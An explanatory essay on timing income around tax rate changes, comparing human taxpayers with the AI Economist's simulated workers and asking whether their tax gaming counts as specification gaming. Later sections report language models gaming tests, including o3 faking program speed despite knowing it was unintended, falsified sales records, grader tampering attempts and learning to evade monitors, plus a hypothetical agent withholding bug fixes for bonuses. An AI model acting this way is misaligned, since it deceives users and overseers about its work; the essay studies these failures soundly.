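People still time their income around tax changes. On 30 March 2026, Wellway's *Extracting Dividends from Your Company Ahead of the April 2026 Tax Rise* advised British shareholders that they might benefit from taking dividends before 6 April, when the basic tax rate on dividends rose from 8.75% to 10.75% and the higher rate from 33.75% to 35.75%. Taking a £10,000 dividend early would save £200 for someone who stayed in the same band. But if taking it early moved the whole dividend from the basic band into the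 higher one, the person would pay £2,300 more. Spreading income evenly across years can therefore conflict with moving it to the year with lower rates.

### Company directors paid in a single week

The closest real match to the simulated workers comes from National Insurance, which British workers pay on their earnings. Most employees' contributions are calculated separately for each week or month, and employees used to pay nothing on earnings above an upper limit. According to HMRC, the UK tax authority, a company director could therefore avoid most of the employee's contribution by taking a whole year's pay in one week.

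Suppose the contribution is 10% of weekly pay up to £200, with nothing due on pay above that. A director who takes £200 every week owes £20 each time, or £1,040 a year. One who takes the same £10,400 in a single week owes £20. The director's position is much like that of a worker under a tax schedule with falling rates, except that the periods are weeks.

The government closed this gap in April 1983 by calculating directors' contributions annually. The intervals between payments no longer matter, and the yearly limits are 52 times the weekly ones, according to HMRC's *National Insurance Manual*. HMRC still includes the rules for directors in its 2026–27 guidance. The annual calculation works like income averaging, but only within a year.

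HMRC also has a more general power to direct how irregular or unequal payments are treated for National Insurance if they reduce someone's contributions. It doesn't have to show that the employer meant to reduce them.

The rate of employee contributions still falls at higher levels of yearly pay. In a worked example from ACCA, an accountancy body, employees pay 8% on pay between £12,570 and £50,270 and 2% above that. If these contributions were the only charge, a director could save money by alternating between years of high and low pay. Income tax removes the advantage, because its rate rises from 20% to 40% at £50,270.

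| Pay over two years | National Insurance | Income tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,270 in both | £6,032 | £15,080 | £21,112 |
| £12,570, then £87,970 | £3,770 | £22,620 | £26,390 |

The combined marginal rate rises with income from 28% to 42%, so the director should keep income even from year to year. Alternating between high and low income would save tax only if the combined rate of all the taxes fell as income rose, not just the rate of one of them.

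### The British £100,000 band

British income tax does have a downward kink at a higher income. Everyone starts with a personal allowance of £12,570, on which they owe no tax. Above £100,000, they lose £1 of the allowance for every £2 they earn. Each extra pound of salary then costs 40p in ordinary tax and another 20p through the lost allowance. The marginal rate is therefore 60% until the allowance runs out at £125,140, and then drops to 45%.

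The table applies the 2026–27 income tax rates for England to someone who can choose when to receive a salary. It leaves out National Insurance.

| Average salary | Tax over two equal years | Uneven alternative | Tax on the alternative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £90,000 | £46,864 | £60,000 and £120,000 | £50,864 | +£4,000 |
| £112,570 | £69,948 | £100,000 and £125,140 | £69,948 | 0 |
| £125,140 | £85,032 | £100,000 and £150,280 | £81,261 | −£3,771 |

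Alternating helps only the person with the highest average, who saves about 4% of the two-year tax bill. Under the invented schedule from earlier sections, perfect timing saved the skilled worker 35%. That schedule has a much wider high-rate band and a larger drop in the rate above it. The British band covers only £25,140, and income above it is still taxed at a higher rate than income below it.

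Published advice about this band usually recommends keeping income steady rather than alternating it. interactive investor's *The dividends and savings interest £100K tax trap* suggests spreading income across tax years, or deferring it, to stay under £100,000, which is sensible for someone who only occasionally earns more than that. Solo Director Tax Pro suggests that a director's company pay into the director's pension instead, which keeps income out of the band without making the salary uneven.

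Americans who give to charity can reduce their taxes by making two years' gifts in one year. Under a simplified version of the US rules, a couple can deduct either a standard $30,000 or their actual deductible expenses. Suppose they give $15,000 a year to charity and have $10,000 of other deductible expenses. Their expenses come to $25,000, so they take the standard deduction every year, or $60,000 over two years. If they make both years' gifts in the first year, they can deduct $40,000 that year and the standard $30,000 the next. The extra $10,000 of deductions saves them $2,400 at a tax rate of 24%.

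This alternation works for the same mathematical reason as tax gaming, although the couple's earnings never change. Their deduction each year is the larger of two amounts, so giving unevenly from year to year raises their total deductions. They also don't need an employer's help, since they decide when to give.

### Paid players in the AI Economist

People have also faced the AI Economist's tax schedules, in the Mechanical Turk trials mentioned earlier. Zheng and colleagues put players in groups of four and paid them according to how well they did. The trials had no trading, and tax rates stayed fixed during each episode. For the Saez schedule, they used the average of the rates the Saez planner had set in the simulation.

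These players had more reason to time their income than most real taxpayers. Each player's bonus was six cents per point of utility at the end of an episode, and utility depended on their final coins and labour. Like the simulated workers, they had no living costs to cover, so they lost nothing by earning unevenly. Only building counted as labour, so they could also collect wood and stone in one tax year and save them for the next without adding to their labour.

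The rewards for good timing were small, though. If the players' utility followed the same formula as the trained workers', an extra 10 coins would have been worth about 20 cents to a player who already had 100. The players also had little time to learn, because the practice rounds gave no information about taxes and each set of four episodes included only ten tax years under each schedule.

The screen showed the current tax rate and the time left in the tax year, but its advice on how many more houses to build covered only that year. Someone who followed it might have stopped building in the high-rate band, even though saving materials for a much bigger year would have earned more.

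Zheng and colleagues don't report whether players timed their income, but their data could show it. After removing episodes with very low output, they kept 111, which should give about 4,440 yearly incomes. They also asked players afterwards what their strategy was and whether they had built more houses than the screen recommended. The answers might show whether anyone planned across tax years, which the trained workers' incomes cannot show.

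### People and simulated workers compared

The evidence on people makes it plausible that a taxpayer with control over its income would learn to time it. But most of that evidence is about people who had a different reason to move income than the simulated workers did, and who differed from them in other ways too.

| | People | Simulated workers |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mostly smooth their income or move it to a year with a lower rate | Earn unevenly under rates that fall over part of the range |
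| Means | Keep profits in a company, delay pay or choose when to exercise options | Can store materials and build later, or work less in some years |
| Knowledge | Often know next year's rates, but many overlook the opportunity | Receive the current rates at every step, but not next year's |
| Frictions | Living costs, employers and legal limits | Competition for materials, limited time and income that comes in lumps |

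A simulated worker's stockpile of wood and stone most closely resembles profit that an owner keeps in a company. In both cases, the taxpayer does some of the work in one year and receives the taxable income in another. The company usually pays corporation tax on the profit before the owner receives it, but the simulated worker owes no tax on its materials. A Danish employee who delays a December salary has already done all the work and changes only the payment date, whereas the simulated worker must still build the house in the year it receives the income.

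Danish employees had seven months to prepare for the 2010 tax cut, while a simulated worker under the trained planner learns each year's rates only when the year begins. Waiting for a specific tax cut should therefore be harder in the simulation. Alternating between high and low incomes suits the simulated workers better because it doesn't require a forecast if the tax schedule keeps roughly the same shape.

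High earners do most of the shifting in both Denmark and the simulation, but for different reasons. Every Dane in the group with monthly earnings above about 35,000 kroner saved 7% in tax on whatever income they moved. The best-paid shifted more often, probably because they had more money at stake and more influence over their employers. In the simulation, a worker needs high skill to earn enough to reach the low-rate band.

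Real and simulated taxpayers may differ most in how readily they respond to a small gain. Delaying one month's pay raised a high-earning Dane's yearly income after tax by about 1.5%, yet most of those who knew about it still did nothing. A person has to notice the saving, decide it is worth the trouble and perhaps ask a reluctant employer to delay the pay. A simulated worker needs none of these steps, because training can improve its timing a little whenever a change in timing happens to bring more reward.

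## Is it specification gaming?

The workers maximised their own reward, as the researchers intended, so they did not game it. Tax gaming counts as specification gaming only if we treat the tax schedule as the specification, and even then it depends on what the worker would have done if it couldn't time its income.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective but misses the outcome its designer wanted. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues describe an example in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

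That case has one designer, one reward and one agent. A worker in the AI Economist might game either the utility formula that the researchers wrote or the taxes that the planner sets.

### The workers' own reward

Zheng and colleagues wanted simulated people who like money and dislike labour, so that they could see how such people respond to tax. The workers' utility describes those preferences directly, unlike the height of the block, which was a stand-in for a finished stack. A worker that cuts its tax bill by earning unevenly is therefore doing what the researchers built it to do. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues presented the behaviour as a sign of how rich their simulation was.

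Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether a loophole is welcome depends on what the agent is for. Someone testing a learning algorithm can be pleased when an agent finds one, because it shows that the algorithm works, but someone who needs the agent to stack blocks can't. Researchers who want to model taxpayers are closer to the person testing the algorithm.

One objection is that a specification includes the simulated world as well as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming, as when a robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. One test of whether the workers exploited a bug is whether the designers would have fixed it. If a worker had found a way to sell the same unit of wood twice, Zheng and colleagues would presumably have fixed the code and discarded the runs. But they kept the runs with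 tax gaming and based their welfare results on them. Most real income taxes also treat each year separately, so it's hard to call that a bug.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. Timing income scores highly. Nobody planned it, but the researchers who ran the tax simulation had no objection to it, so it meets the second condition only if "unintended" just means "unforeseen".

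### The tax schedule as a rule with a purpose

The argument for calling it specification gaming is based on the tax schedule. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues wrote that taxation can be seen as a form of *reward shaping*, adding bonuses or penalties to an agent's reward to steer its behaviour. Reward shaping is a well-known source of specification gaming. In a boat-racing game, designers gave an agent extra points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

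Shaping rewards avoid this problem if they are *potential-based*, meaning that the designer gives every situation a fixed score and rewards the agent only for changes in that score. A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing overall (ignoring discounting). The green blocks gave a reward on every lap, so the total depended on the route. A yearly income tax has a similar weakness, because the total bill depends on how a worker divides its income among the years. Under Vickrey's cumulative tax, the total depends only on how much the worker earned.

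Specification gaming requires a purpose that the behaviour defeats. A human lawmaker might want people who earn more over their lives to pay more tax, but the trained planner's only goal is a high welfare score. That score includes no penalty for avoiding tax, so workers defeat the planner's goal only if they lower the score.

Whether timing lowers the score depends on what it is compared with. The score is equality times productivity, and it rises by one for each coin of tax the richest worker pays. Under the invented schedule, whose rate drops from 50% to 20% at 160 coins, the skilled worker from earlier sections earns 1,810 coins over ten years with perfect timing. The table compares its tax with what it would owe in two cases where it couldn't time its income.

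| Without timing, the worker would earn | Tax without timing | Tax with timing | Effect of timing on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 coins a year | 722 | 470 | −252 |
| 100 coins a year | 380 | 470 | +90 |

The second case can arise because timing changes the incentive to work. For a worker on a steady 100 coins a year, perfect timing cuts the tax on extra income from 50% to 27.7%, so the worker may decide to earn much more. Going from 100 coins a year to 181 would take an elasticity of about 1.6, ignoring the tax revenue the worker gets back. That is higher than Zheng and colleagues' estimate of 0.87, but lower than the value of about 3 that worked best in the Saez formula. So timing may sometimes have helped the planner, but we can't tell how often from the published results.

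The Saez planner is a better candidate for specification gaming, because its formula gives a skilled worker who deliberately earns little in one year the weight meant for a poor worker. This follows the formula but defeats its purpose, regardless of the effect on total revenue.

### Is the workers' reward a hackable proxy?

A formal definition might settle the matter without guessing at purposes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, *π* and *π*′, for which

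*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

*J* is a policy's expected total reward, so the policy that is better under one reward is worse under the other. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot earns 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would have preferred the two rooms.

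In the tax case, *J*₁ is the skilled worker's utility and *J*₂ is the planner's score. Under *π*, the worker earns 181 coins every year. Under *π*′, the worker earns the same total with perfect timing. Switching from *π* to *π*′ gains the worker 189 coins for about the same labour and lowers the planner's score by 252, so the pair *J*₁ and *J*₂ is hackable.

Almost any pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Their theorem covers one agent in a fixed world, so to apply it here we have to hold the tax rule and the other workers' behaviour constant. The workers' and planner's rewards rank policies differently, so they are hackable under every tax.

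Under the US Federal schedule, uneven income never saves tax, but a builder in the 24% band might skip a house worth 22.2 coins because the labour isn't worth it. That raises the builder's utility and costs the planner 5.3 coins of revenue. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, this ordinary decision to work less is as much evidence of hackability as tax gaming is. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and add that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

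*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) offers a narrower test. It requires that the proxy be a reasonable one to begin with, and it sets a threshold below which the true reward has to fall. In the version given by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward when the agent follows some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does:

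*J*_true(best policy for the proxy) < *J*_true(reference policy).

A skilled worker's utility probably correlates with the planner's score, because the more it builds, the more tax it pays and the more materials it tends to buy from others. Nobody seems to have measured this. The formula requires an explicit choice of reference worker, and whether timing counts as hacking again depends on that choice. If the reference worker earns a steady 181 coins, perfect timing lowers the score and counts as hacking. If it earns a steady 100 because the 50% rate discourages it from earning more, timing raises the score and doesn't count as hacking.

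### A contract with a missing term

Economists and lawyers have long studied rules that don't capture what their authors intended. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI agent's reward with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Writing one is almost never possible, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter.

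People can work under incomplete contracts because the written terms aren't the whole agreement. Suppose a contract pays someone to carry boxes across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way. A human mover walks around it, knowing that courts, employers and other people will hold them responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

British tax law has something like these implied terms. For instance, HMRC can direct that irregular payments be treated differently, even when the ordinary rules permit the arrangement. The simulation has no court, no tax authority with discretion and no social disapproval. The tax schedule alone determines what a worker owes for any pattern of income, so a worker that follows it has no unwritten duty to earn steadily.

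The missing term would be enforceable, since the program has each worker's income for every year and could tax the average. Zheng and colleagues restricted the planner to seven rates on a single year's income so that they could compare its taxes with real ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would class this as saving design effort. They also describe contracts that the parties leave incomplete because they expect to renegotiate. The trained planner does something similar when it resets its rates each year, but it can change only the rates, not the rule that each year's income is taxed separately.

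The comparison with contracts fits the AI Economist better than it fits most AI systems. Human employees have their own interests, so an employer has to pay them to act in the employer's interest. An AI agent normally gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their goals match. The simulated workers are an exception because the researchers deliberately gave them interests that conflict with the planner's. Rewarding every worker for social welfare would remove any reason to game the tax, but the simulation would no longer be useful for studying taxpayers.

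### A response the planner should expect

If workers are supposed to pursue their own interests, tax gaming looks like an ordinary move in a game whose rules the planner wrote. Economists call the design of such rules *mechanism design*. The designer assumes that people will do whatever suits them under each possible rule, and picks the rule with the best result. Zheng and colleagues describe their tax problem this way. With *τ* for the tax rates, *b*(*τ*) for the workers' best response to them and *W* for welfare, the planner looks for the rates that maximise

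*W*(*τ*, *b*(*τ*)).

Any profitable timing is already part of *b*(*τ*). A planner that accounts for this expects some gaming and accepts it if the alternative schedules are worse.

A planner makes a mistake if it treats *b* as fixed. If a worker earns 181 coins a year, the planner might introduce the invented schedule expecting to collect 722 coins over ten years, but collect only 470 once the worker learns to time its income. This is an example of the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that statistical relationships from past behaviour can break down when policy changes, because people change their decisions in response. The Saez planner was open to this criticism in 2022 because its regression estimate of the elasticity came from workers under flat taxes, which gave little information about how they would time their income under falling rates.

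Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers and the planner adapt to each other. That is right about responses the workers have already learned, but the planner can't account for tricks they haven't found yet. Suppose that by the end of training, the skilled worker has learned to earn 322 coins in each of five years and 40 in each of the other five, and pays 542 in tax overall. If it later discovers the best pattern, its tax falls to 470 under the same schedule. Krakovna and colleagues note more generally that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one misses, so a rule that seemed safe can fail as agents improve. The planner had also never trained with people, so it had no experience of how human players would respond to the fixed schedule they were given.

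### What happens to income as a measure

The tax depends on yearly income because that usually gives some indication of how well off a worker is. When workers time their income, it no longer does. A skilled worker who earns 510 coins in each of three years and 40 in each of the other seven is much richer than a gatherer who earns a steady 100 a year, but in seven years out of ten the tax treats the skilled worker as the poorer of the two.

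This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen, two of which correspond to the dispute over luck and learning. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the true quantity plus noise, so selecting high values also selects for noise. If the workers' incomes were uneven by accident, the tax on a good year was partly a tax on luck, and the workers were not gaming it.

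In *adversarial* Goodhart, another party with its own goals causes the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The regulator attaches an incentive to a measure, and the agent shifts that measure by changing something the regulator had assumed was constant. In the tax case, that would be the year in which a worker builds its houses. So if the workers did learn to time their income, this category fits.

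The planner receives workers' past incomes, so workers might also hold back income this year to influence next year's rates. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists "spoofing" another party's inputs among the failures that arise between several agents. Zheng and colleagues don't report looking for this behavior.

But the workers could distort only the tax base. The program calculates the planner's score from the coins the workers hold, so a rich worker can't look poor on that measure by timing income. If gaming reduces welfare, the planner's reward falls and training pushes the planner towards different tax rates.

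### How language models game their tests

Recent language models have gamed their rewards in ways that look quite different. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, it asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster program. The model's program copied the answer the scoring system had already worked out and interfered with the timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR asked the model ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

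METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one research task. Models may also try to cheat when there is nothing to gain. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every route to the answers from a set of programming problems, and nearly all the models still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers. Simulated workers could likewise keep earning unevenly out of habit under tax rates that no longer rewarded it.

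One of the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is closer to the tax case. A model has to record its sales on the last day of the quarter, and its valid sales fall short of its quota. It can reach the quota by logging a sale that doesn't count, such as a colleague's. This resembles tax evasion, because the record is false. The equivalent of tax gaming would be to delay a genuine sale when the quota was already assured or out of reach, and close it in a quarter when it was needed to meet the quota.

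| | Simulated workers | Language models in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Their own, opposed to the planner's by design | Supposed to match the user's |
| Method | Follow every rule and choose when to earn | Often bypass the task, falsify a record or interfere with the scoring |
| Rule-setter | Learns alongside them and can change the rates every year | Usually fixed during a test |
| Finding the exploit beforehand | Possible from the tax schedule alone | Difficult, because it can depend on any detail of the software |
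| Knowledge of what the designer wanted | None | Can often describe it accurately |

The last difference matters most in deciding whether to call the behaviour cheating. A simulated worker has no information about what a tax is for, so it can't disregard that purpose. A language model fails in a way that no simulated worker can if it is able to explain why its plan is not what the user wanted but carries it out anyway.

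A flawed reward can also mislead a model without any conflict of interest. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more, and their answers were used to train new models, which made the problem worse. The AI Economist also has a feedback loop, between its workers and the planner that sets their rules, but the planner's score comes from the workers' actual coins and labour, which can correct a mistake instead of amplifying it.

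### Setting incentives for AI agents

The most direct lesson for people who reward AI agents is to check what happens when a reward is calculated separately for each period. Suppose a software agent fixes 15 bugs a week and earns a bonus in any week when it reports at least 20 fixes. If it reports each week's fixes that week, it never earns the bonus. If it holds back five of the first week's fixes, it can report 10 fixes that week and 20 the next, earning one bonus for the same 30 fixes. Users wait a week longer for five of them. As with the tax, a designer can work out this exploit by hand before training anything. Rewarding the total number of fixes over the whole project removes it, unless the project is itself one of several periods that are rewarded separately.

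Keeping the measure of success where the agent can't change it also helps. The planner's score stayed valid despite tax gaming because the workers couldn't alter it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, applies the same principle. Agents tried to exploit the test in 38 of 2,912 trials, but tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. This doesn't prevent exploits that stay within the rules, such as tax gaming.

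Training the rule-setter together with the agents is also a useful precaution, for the reason Zheng and colleagues give. But this covers only the tricks agents have found so far, so a designer should then freeze the rule and train new, stronger agents against it. If they do much better for themselves while the designer's measure falls, the rule needs more work.

Designers of language models would find the planner's tolerance of gaming much harder to copy. The planner could ignore how workers reduced their taxes because its welfare score was, by definition, its whole objective. Designers of language models have no score that covers everything they care about. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that a complete contract for a language model would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output, which isn't feasible. A high score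 therefore doesn't show that an exploit did no harm, because the score may not measure that harm.

Designers also can't rely on an agent to supply the missing terms, even if it understands them. METR tried adding instructions to one of its tasks and ran each version 20 times. According to figures reproduced by MIRI, o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended. A difference of three runs could be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and models and found that telling a model not to exploit a specific feature of its task, or letting it give up, substantially reduced gaming but didn't end it. They also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models,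 so instructions may have to counteract the effects of training.

Penalizing language models is riskier than penalizing simulated taxpayers. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming a task can teach it to game the task in ways the monitor misses. The simulated workers can't hide income, so a planner could remove the gain from timing by switching to Vickrey's tax, without having to catch anyone.
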